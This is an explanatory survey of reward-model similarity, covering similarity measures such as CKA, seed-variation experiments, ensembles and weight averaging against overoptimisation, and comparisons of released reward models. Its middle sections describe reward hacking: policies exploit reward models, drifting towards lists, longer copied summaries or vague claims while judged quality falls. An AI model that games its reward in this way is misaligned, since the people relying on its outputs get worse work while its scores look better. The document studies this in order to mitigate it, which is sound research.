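$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each model defines a table, $XX^{\top}$ or $YY^{\top}$, of dot products between the hidden states of every pair of inputs. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly has no effect on CKA, but stretching it in one direction does.

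Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\;\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

With both matrices scaled to norm 1, it runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$. If the widths differ, zeros fill out the narrower matrix.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest inputs in each model and computes the share that appear on both lists, then averages this share over all inputs. Changes in distance don't affect the score if the neighbours stay the same. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

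A linear map between the models allows rotation, stretching and mixing. The usual score is the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Comparing representations by fitting a linear map between them requires a lot of data. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all full-rank representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map fitted to 2,000 responses can match any other representation of those responses. Researchers therefore have to fit the map on one large set of inputs and test it on another.

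The map also has to predict well in both directions. Suppose one model's hidden state contains two numbers and another's contains the same two plus a third, unrelated one of equal variance. The larger state predicts the smaller perfectly, but the smaller explains only two thirds of the variance in the larger. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) recommends taking the lower of the two results.

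Model stitching is a functional test in which a fitted map carries one model's hidden states into another model, whose head then makes the prediction. This test is weaker than it sounds for reward models with a linear head, because a linear map followed by a linear head is also a linear head. If researchers fit the map to reproduce the second model's rewards, they learn only whether some linear head on the first model could produce those rewards. The test is more demanding if they fit the map to the second model's hidden states or allow only rotations.

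### Same scores, different representations, and the reverse

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Four responses to a question cover every combination of correct or wrong and short or long. A reward model represents each response as a point (±1, ±1), where the first coordinate is +1 if the response is correct and the second is +1 if it is short. The model's head gives correctness a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, so the rewards are 3 for correct and short, 1 for correct and long, −1 for wrong and short, and −3 for wrong and long.

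A second model stretches the correctness axis tenfold but has a correctness weight of 0.2 instead of 2, so its rewards are identical to the first model's. For CKA, $Y^{\top}X$ has 40 and 4 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 1,616. The denominator is about 5.66 × 400, so CKA is about 0.71. Two other models keep the original points and change only the head, one by swapping the weights and the other by reversing their signs.

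| Compared with the original model | Tau | CKA | Procrustes distance | Neighbour overlap ($k=2$) | Linear map $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axis stretched tenfold, weight shrunk tenfold | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% | 1 |
| Same points, weights swapped | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Same points, signs of weights reversed | −1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Successful preference training could easily produce a head with swapped weights, though not a reversed one. A model with swapped weights scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one, and no comparison of hidden states would detect this.

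Stretching the model changes none of its scores, but Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should still detect it, because scale affects learning. If training continued on the heads of these two models, one gradient step would change the reward along the correctness axis a hundred times as much in the stretched model. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different starting weights tend to have the most variance in the same directions, which a measure unaffected by stretching would not detect.

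Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that the function a two-layer linear network computes does not, in general, determine its hidden representations. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing the input weights $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and the output weights $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. The hidden states can therefore take almost any shape, and Braun and colleagues made one set form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's predicted labels on the training set.

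This freedom shrinks if the network must also tolerate noise in its weights. Among linear networks that fit the data, those least sensitive to such noise all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Performing well on new data does not require this table. So two networks may have similar representations because they share a bias towards robust or small-weight solutions, as well as a task.

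In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small language models on geometric questions about 5,075 cities. Models that learnt the same task to high accuracy from different seeds still varied substantially in CKA.

Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, Almudévar and Ortega found that high representational similarity was sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They count two representations as functionally similar if they support equally good predictions once a suitable map or head is in place. The original and reversed reward models meet this definition because the same information is available to both heads, so the finding does not contradict the reversed-head example. Functional similarity in this sense does not establish that the heads the developers actually trained agree.

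### Finding what similar models have in common

Researchers can also ask which reward models in a large group resemble each other and why. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, builds a table of how similarly one brain or network responds to each pair of stimuli, builds the same table for another, and correlates the two tables.

Christian and colleagues adapted the idea by using reward models in place of stimuli. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the main table holds the tau for each pair. They then built a table for each of four candidate causes. In the base-model table, a pair gets 1 if both models come from the same base and 0 otherwise, and the developer table works the same way. The size table uses $1/(1+|\text{difference in billions of parameters}|)$, so a 27-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model get 0.05. The fourth table applies the same formula to positions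 on a leaderboard. They then regressed the tau table on the other four to estimate how much each cause explains when the others are held constant. The same regression would work with CKA in place of tau.

Released models are a poor sample for separating such causes. In this set, all three 27-billion-parameter models came from Gemma and all five 8-billion-parameter models from Llama, so the effects of size and base model are hard to tell apart. The 45 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. Ordinary significance tests assume independence, so they tend to overstate the evidence. Shuffling the models' labels many times and repeating the regression gives a fairer test.

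### What inflates a similarity score

Two reward models can have a CKA of 0.8 even if their representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations have a positive expected CKA, which grows with the ratio of width $d$ to the number of inputs $n$. For independent random representations with equal variance in every direction, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline of $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

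Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so no simple formula gives their baseline. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by permutation. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's hidden state in one model is paired with a random input's hidden state in the other, and recompute the similarity. After 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one and take the 191st as a threshold $t$, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. The calibrated score is

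$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

If the raw CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.25. The p-value is (k + 1)/201, where k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.

Searching for the best match between layers inflates the score further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance similarities will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all of a model's layers and recording the maximum similarity, so that the baseline includes the search. After both corrections, most of the apparent convergence between vision and language models disappeared when measured with CKA but remained when measured with nearest neighbours. Comparing only the hidden states that feed the reward heads requires no search.

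Hidden states also reflect what a text is about, so two models can agree closely on topics while disagreeing about which responses are better. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. Both models put the prompts at +10 and −10 on one axis and the responses at +1 and −1 on another, but they place the second prompt's responses in opposite order. If each head uses only the response axis, the models agree about one prompt and disagree about the other, so their average tau is 0, but their CKA is 0.9999. Subtracting each prompt's average hidden state first, as with the scores, lowers CKA to 0. Responses to the same prompt also violate the permutation test's assumption that inputs are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles, which for reward models would mean shuffling responses only within a prompt.

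Model families use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, so the same response may be twelve tokens in one model and fourteen in the other. Hidden states therefore can't be matched token by token, but researchers can compare the last hidden state or an average over the whole response. Single-token answers can be compared only if both vocabularies contain the token, and even then the comparison can be misleading, because both families have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

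The most important baseline for reward models is their similarity before preference training. Two reward models built on the same base model start with identical representations, and a short fine-tuning run may change them little. If the base model stays frozen, as in *OR Else*, the representations passed to the two heads have a CKA of exactly 1, even if one head was trained on helpfulness labels and the other on the same labels reversed. For reward models with different base models, the baseline is the similarity between those base models. If two base models have a CKA of 0.70 and their reward models have a CKA of 0.72 on the same inputs, preference training has added only 0.02.

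## Experiments that change only the random seed

Training a reward model many times on the same preferences, changing only the seed, is the cleanest way to measure how often such models disagree. Any disagreement can't be due to differences in the annotators, architecture or training recipe.

### How much the seed changes a ranking

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size to separate the effects of the pretraining seed from those of the fine-tuning seed. Reward models fine-tuned from the same copy of T5 differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while those from different copies also differ in their pretraining seed.

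For the TL;DR task, the reward models learnt from comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and for Helpfulness, from comparisons of a chat assistant's replies. For XSum/NLI, they learnt instead from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another, and the researchers used them to score how faithful a summary was to a news article. Accuracy on XSum/NLI rose from 86.7% at the smallest model size to 91.3% at the largest, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.5 to 1.2 points.

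On the two preference tasks, the researchers also sampled new responses from a policy and recorded how often two reward models chose the same response out of sixteen as the best.

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy | Same winner, shared pretraining run | Same winner, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
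| TL;DR, 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Changing the seed shifts accuracy by less than a point, but it often changes which summary wins. At 3 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the winning summary on 43% of prompts. All these reward models still agree far more often than two models choosing at random, which would agree on about 6% of prompts.

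Larger reward models were more accurate but not more alike. When two models shared a pretraining run, their agreement fell with size on both tasks. When they didn't, it stayed at around 40%. The gap between the two kinds of pair narrowed with scale, from 21 points to 11 on Helpfulness, though it didn't disappear, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress. The fine-tuning seed seems to matter more as models grow, and the pretraining seed adds less on top of it.

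Agreeing on the best of sixteen summaries is harder than agreeing on the better of two. On pairs, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed 86% of the time (Kendall's tau of 0.72) if they shared a pretraining run and 78% of the time (0.56) if they didn't. Both rates are well above the 59% agreement that models of this accuracy would reach on held-out pairs if their mistakes were independent.

Reward models also usually gave high scores to the response that another model ranked first. When a 3-billion-parameter summarization reward model picked the best of 64 samples, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average sample. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave that response 89% of this gain on average, and models from other runs gave it 76%. The shares were almost the same for the better of two samples, at 90% and 76%. At the smaller model sizes, the share from other runs fell by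 only two or three percentage points between the best of two and the best of 64. So choosing from more of a fixed policy's samples did little to make the reward models diverge. They disagreed more often about which response ranked first, but that happens whenever there are more responses to choose from.

Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of reward models. The average correlation fell over training. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs. Part of the fall might occur because a heavily optimised policy often produces very similar responses. Two reward models could easily order five near-identical summaries differently without disagreeing about anything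 important.

### What combining several seeds can repair

If some of a reward model's errors come from its seed, combining models trained with different seeds should cancel some of those errors. An ensemble scores each response with every member and merges the scores by some rule. Suppose four members give a bad response a score of 0, and a fifth mistakenly gives it 5. The mean is 1, and the median and minimum are both 0. The mean minus the standard deviation is −1, because this rule lowers the score when members disagree. If all five members make the same mistake and give the response 5, every one of these rules returns 5.

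Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from one pretraining run with five fine-tuning seeds or from five separate pretraining runs. They evaluated responses with a larger T5 reward model, which had 79.5% accuracy on TL;DR and 71.5% on Helpfulness. The table gives the share of prompts on which this larger model scored the selected response higher than one from the unoptimised policy. Selection used 3-billion-parameter reward models, with best-of-64 for TL;DR and best-of-32 for Helpfulness.

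| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tuning seeds | TL;DR, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

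Every ensemble beat the average single model. On TL;DR, the choice of members mattered more than the choice of rule, since even the worst rule with separately pretrained members beat the best rule with members from a single pretraining run. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for the smaller summary models.

The differences were larger under reinforcement learning, especially with weak reward models. On Helpfulness, the researchers trained policies against the 220-million-parameter reward models and lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.025, which let the policy drift further. With a single reward model, the judge's average score for the policy fell from 1.43 to −0.35. With an average over five fine-tuning seeds, it fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and with an average over five pretraining seeds, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. In this failure, called overoptimisation or reward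 hacking, the policy keeps earning more reward from the model that trains it while its responses get worse.

With 3-billion-parameter summary models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same under the mean rule, at 2.36 and 2.37, while a single model scored 1.73. Under the median rule, the separately pretrained ensemble still scored higher, at 2.43 compared with 2.21. The advantage of separate pretraining therefore seems to shrink with model size, as the gap in agreement does.

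The T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences, to compare the responses as well. The ensembles again did better than single models. But PaLM 2's comparisons showed more reward hacking than the T5 judge's, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

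### Why another experiment was more optimistic

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, concluded that ensembles practically eliminate the problem. Their five members shared one base model from the Pythia family, along with all their data and hyperparameters, so only the fine-tuning seed differed. They compared the mean and the minimum with a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance:

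$$R(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-w\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of members and $w$ sets the price of disagreement. In the example with the blind spot, the variance is 4, so a $w$ of 0.5 gives the bad response −1.

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, both to label preferences in the training pairs and later to evaluate the policies. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

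The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did overoptimise with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large and produced a noticeably worse policy.

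The two teams agree that several fine-tuning seeds are better than one. They disagree about how much of the problem remains, probably in large part because their experimental designs differ. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new responses, so an ensemble can average away the resulting errors unusually easily. Human annotators have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which every ensemble member can learn. Evaluation with a gold model also misses any hack that the gold model itself rewards.

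The teams also optimised to different degrees. Coste and colleagues mostly ran reinforcement learning for 3,000 steps and tracked reward and drift throughout. Eisenstein and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength. They argue that a policy measured partway through training may not yet exploit its reward model as effectively as it could.

### Errors that survive a change of seed

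Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked simple features of the responses their policies wrote. They trained the policies against five separately pretrained reward models with 770 million parameters each, and against the mean of the five.

On Helpfulness, the policies drifted towards answering in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After reinforcement learning, about half of the responses were lists for three of the five policies and for the policy trained on the ensemble. On TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length, as did the amount of text they copied from the original post. Summaries from the policies trained for faithfulness became short and vague and left out numbers, because summaries that make few claims are seldom wrong.

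The longer summaries are fairly easy to explain. Annotators slightly preferred longer and more extractive summaries, all the reward models learnt this, and optimisation exaggerated it. The lists are harder to explain, because the labels didn't favour them, at least by this count. Something else that the reward models shared, perhaps the architecture, the pretraining corpus or the training objective, must have led several of them to favour lists. The seed still mattered, because only three of the five policies went as far towards lists as the ensemble did.

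Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble is useful for flagging responses near the boundary between good and bad, where members trained on the same data tend to differ. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from these experiments that varying the seeds or models in an ensemble doesn't guarantee that optimisation will find different errors in them.

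Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tested whether disagreement among an ensemble of reward models can serve as a warning. They started every member from the same small version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, and gave each a new random final layer. They also varied the data by giving each comparison an equal chance of counting double or not at all, drawn separately for each member.

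They first used the ensemble to choose 4,096 summary comparisons to label from a pool of 92,858. Choosing the comparisons on which its members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this model, so they could measure the error on every comparison exactly.

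Disagreement among the ensemble's members was a poor guide to where the ensemble was wrong. The Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even then, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. However, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that summaries it gave a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred about 70% of the time.

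Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with error because the members shared a base model and so learned similar things. They didn't test this with separately pretrained members. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that such members disagree more and make better ensembles, which fits the suspicion. They didn't repeat the correlation test, though, so it remains unclear how much better disagreement among separately pretrained members would predict errors. The small number of members may also have weakened the correlation, because a variance estimated from three scores is very noisy. Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough.

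Splitting the data differently for each member made no significant difference to the correlation.

### How close runs from one base stay

Averaging the weights of reward models gives another indication of how similar they are. If two networks come from unrelated training runs, averaging their weights usually produces a useless network, because the same position in each does a different job. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, started several reward models from one pretrained language model, gave them different hyperparameters and data orders, and averaged the results into a single model:

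$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the full set of weights from run $i$. The averaged model worked well. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with it had a win rate of 79.4% against a policy trained with a single reward model, as Ramé and colleagues report.

The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which means that every set of weights on the straight line between two fine-tuned models also performs well. Reward models fine-tuned from a shared base tend to have this property, which suggests that they are variations on one solution. If so, agreement among them mostly reflects their common starting point.

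Connected runs still compute somewhat different functions, since averaging them would otherwise gain nothing. Eisenstein's reward models from one pretraining run also often ranked different responses first.

Averaging reward models' weights can also have different effects from averaging their scores. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging scores doesn't improve robustness to noisy labels, although Coste and colleagues saw their largest gains from ensembles when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

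### Ten heads on one frozen model

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan) compared ten reward models trained with the same data and recipe from Gemma-2B-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters. The ten models gave the same response quite different scores, but this is weaker evidence of disagreement than it may appear.

They trained one complete reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then attached nine new reward heads beside the original one, froze everything else, and trained the ten heads for another half pass through the data. Each head is a vector of 2,048 weights, so the ten have 20,480 trainable weights in total.

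The researchers used the ten heads to score the responses in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. Each prompt in this benchmark has an accepted and a rejected response. For each prompt, the researchers computed the variance across heads of the accepted response's score and of the gap between the accepted and rejected scores.

Whatever a head adds to both responses cancels in the gap. If $a$ is the accepted score and $b$ the rejected one,

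$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

If the rejected scores vary about as much as the accepted ones, the fraction of the variance common to both responses is roughly $1-\mathrm{Var}(a-b)/2\mathrm{Var}(a)$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average variances Banerjee and colleagues found.

| Part of RewardBench | Variance of accepted score | Variance of the gap | Share of the spread that cancels |
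|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | about 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | about 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | about 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | about 99% |

Most of the spread is therefore offset, which has no effect on the optimal policy. On Reasoning, offset accounts for almost all of the spread. The medians for the gap are lower still, at 0.01 on Reasoning and 0.24 on Chat-Hard, so a minority of prompts accounts for much of the remaining variance.

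Even the remaining variance may not mean that the heads prefer different responses. If one head scores two responses 3 and 1 and another scores them 6 and 2, the gaps differ but the order is the same. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used the same ten heads and concluded that the spread reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences". Their results show that the heads differ by more than an offset, but the heads could still differ mainly in scale. Neither paper reports how often two heads put the same pair in opposite order, which is the measurement needed to settle this.

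The ten heads also had little opportunity to become independent. They all used the same hidden state as input, so they could differ only in how they weighted it. They trained together on the same batches in the same order. The nine new heads differed from each other only in their random starting weights. The original head had already trained with the rest of the network, which could have added to the measured spread.

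With the base frozen, training a head amounts to logistic regression on differences between hidden states. This problem is convex, so different seeds can't settle into separate local minima. With long enough training, the ten heads would have agreed about every gap that the data constrain, but training was probably too short for that. Banerjee and colleagues used a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and shrank over 2,060 steps, so the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.01 in total. New layers of this width commonly start with random weights of about that size, so a good part of the starting values may have survived. Much of the spread could therefore come from initialisation rather than from anything the heads learnt about preferences.

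Disagreement of this limited kind can still be useful. In a later experiment, Banerjee and colleagues put twenty heads on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and this time trained the whole network, which the heads still shared. The heads' accuracy averaged only 58.6%. The researchers used them to train policies, dividing each centred reward by its variance across the heads so that responses the heads disagreed on counted for less. They then used a separate reward model to measure how often the trained policy was worse than its starting point.

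For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with the loosest limit on drift, this happened 64% of the time with ordinary rewards and 5% of the time with adjusted rewards. For a smaller Pythia policy, the rate fell from 38% to 25%. The variance penalty from Coste and colleagues made almost no difference in either case.

### Larger models

The largest reward models in Eisenstein's comparison have 3 billion parameters, and there is less evidence about the effect of seeds on larger ones. Some researchers now repeat reward-model training on larger base models as a routine check. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that follow explicit rules, compares three kinds of reward model built on Qwen3.5-9B. Its designers trained each kind three times, with the same data splits, optimiser and number of passes through the data. Such repeats help distinguish a better method from a lucky run, but they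 all start from the same pretrained model.

Varying the pretraining seed at this size would require pretraining several large models that are otherwise identical. At smaller sizes, anyone can extend the original experiment, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all fifteen of their pretrained T5 models. If the trend across those three sizes continued, larger reward models from a single pretraining run would disagree almost as often as models from separate runs. That prediction is based on only three sizes of one older architecture, and the trend could easily stop or reverse in models hundreds of times larger.

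## Comparisons of released reward models

Released reward models differ in many ways at once, including base model, preference data, size and training objective, so comparing them can't isolate causes as cleanly as an experiment that changes only the seed. But it does show how much variation there is among the models a developer might download and train a policy against.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

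Christian and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard: nine from the top twenty, plus the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The models came from five developers. Four of the models used Gemma 2 as their base, and six used a version of Llama 3.

Exhaustive token search scores every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to a prompt, in this case "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and sorts the results. Because the search covers every token, the choice of test responses can't bias the comparison. The method is only practical for very short answers, because Llama 3's vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

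The ten models include the two from one developer whose top answers were "Love" and "Freedom". Their other high-scoring answers mostly differ too. The Gemma-based model's include "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model's include "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience". Christian and colleagues describe the Llama-based model's answers as more individualistic and the Gemma-based model's as more concerned with feelings and other people.

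The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly above "LOVE", at 3.36 versus 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 53% chance that a person would prefer "freedom". Some form of "love" scored highest in eight of the ten models, including four of the six built on Llama. The two families differ more in their other high-scoring tokens. "Freedom" is among the top twenty for three of the Llama-based models and none of the Gemma-based ones.

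The models differ more in their lowest-scored tokens. Those of the developer's Gemma-based model are mostly slurs and words for violence, while those of its Llama-based model are mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. Another model gives some of its lowest scores to the names of several countries in conflict, and yet another to the names of both main US political parties. Some ordinary words for minority groups also score very low, perhaps because they appear mostly in the rejected responses in safety data.

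The theory would predict that reward models disagree about the worst answers. Annotators rarely have to judge whether a slur is a worse reply than a stray piece of code, so the preference data provide almost no information about how to rank the two.

Reward models learn from whole responses, where the value of a word depends on its context, so one-word answers are unusual inputs for them. Two models that disagree about the one-word answer "freedom" might still agree about most essays on freedom.

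### Closer to each other than to the public

All the correlations between the ten models' token rankings were positive. Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors pairs of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 7,530 items and about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. Each reward model scored every item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

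Kendall's tau between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means they agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs. Tau between a reward model and the public averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 across models.

The 0.55 isn't comparable to the tau of 0.56 between Eisenstein's summary models from different pretraining runs, because rankings agree much more easily on items as different as the universe and a sports bra than on several summaries of one post. Even with such varied items, the models' first choices often differed. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

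A little arithmetic shows how much the models share beyond what they have in common with the public. If the scores behind two rankings follow a joint normal distribution, tau corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

$$\rho=\sin\left(\frac{\pi\tau}{2}\right)$$

A tau of 0.29 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, and a tau of 0.55 to 0.76. If each model had learnt the public's ranking with errors unrelated to any other model's, two models would correlate at only about 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, a tau of about 0.12. The observed tau between models, 0.55, is far higher, so the models must depart from the public's ranking in similar ways.

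The public ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th, which is still in the top 5%. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th with the public and 5,913th on average across the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd and 6,591st, respectively.

These gaps don't prove that the models are wrong about what people value. EloEverything's visitors are volunteers who see pictures and answer a vaguer question, and they aren't the people who labelled the preference data. An annotator may think highly of sex and still rate it poorly as a chatbot's answer. The models could therefore agree with each other because they all learnt what annotators want from a chatbot, rather than what EloEverything's visitors value.

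Reward models could also agree for reasons that have little to do with preferences. Christian and colleagues found that more common English words tended to get higher scores. The effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in seven for "the worst thing ever". Common words also tend to be more positive. When the researchers controlled for that, the effect was significant in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that it comes from the base models, which learn to predict common words more often. If so, some of the agreement between reward models comes from how common words are in English.

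### What predicts which models agree

Christian and colleagues then looked for causes with the similarity regression described earlier, which predicts the tau for each pair of models from what the two have in common. They reported in their 2026 follow-up that the choice of base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variance (R² = 0.27). Developer, size and closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard also predicted agreement when each was used alone. The follow-up also included controlled training runs to test the effect of the base model.

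With all four in the regression, leaderboard position took over almost completely. The best model kept only position and base, and explained 80% of the variance:

$$\hat\tau_{ij}=c+0.05\,[\text{same base}]+\frac{0.69}{1+|\text{rank}_i-\text{rank}_j|}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the bracket is 1 if the two models share a base and 0 otherwise. Two models in neighbouring places would have a tau about 0.31 higher than two models twenty places apart. Sharing a base would add only 0.05, and the evidence for that effect was weak once all four causes were included (p < 0.10).

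One interpretation is that reward models converge as they improve. If there is a right ranking of responses, models that get closer to it must also get closer to each other. Christian and colleagues offer a version of this explanation, noting that the leaderboard measures how well models match one external objective.

But the regression doesn't test whether better models agree more, because it uses how close two models are on the leaderboard, regardless of how high they rank. It treats the models in 19th and 20th place as just as similar as those in 2nd and 3rd, while convergence on a right answer would predict more agreement between the higher-ranked pair. Nine of the ten models also came from the top twenty, which leaves little range in quality for testing this.

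Leaderboard position, like size, is hard to separate from the base model in this sample. The models in 2nd, 3rd and 5th place use Gemma 2, the models in 10th, 11th and 12th use Llama 3.1, and the models in 17th, 19th and 20th use Llama 3 or 3.2. Any two models within three places therefore share a base family. If the base-model variable only distinguishes Gemma from Llama, as the follow-up's description suggests, leaderboard position may just be a more detailed label for the base model.

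The calculation itself could also contribute. Christian and colleagues flattened their table of correlations into a list before running the regression. If the list included each model's correlation with itself, which is 1 by definition, those entries would inflate the fit. The regression would attribute most of the fit to leaderboard position, because its similarity score is 1 for a model compared with itself and close to 0 for most other pairs.

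Another possible explanation is that developers have tuned their models for the same benchmark, which makes the models look alike. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared scores on the original RewardBench with scores on their newer, harder version. The two sets of scores were less closely related for other developers' models than for models the researchers had trained themselves. The researchers took this as a sign that developers may have been tuning their models for the original benchmark.

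Shared data could have the same effect. Skywork, which made three of the ten models, also published a widely used set of 80,000 preference pairs. Malik and colleagues describe it as a selection from existing datasets, intended to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) traces the data for another released model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, to the same set, to which GPT-4o added labels for how much better each preferred response was. This model has the highest reported score on the original RewardBench among those the paper compares. Developers who train on versions of the same dataset can easily produce models with similar rankings, whether or not the dataset reflects what people want.

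Recipes differ in ways the regression can't account for. ArmoRM, one of the ten, predicts 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Its agreement or disagreement with the others could come from this design, its data or its base model.

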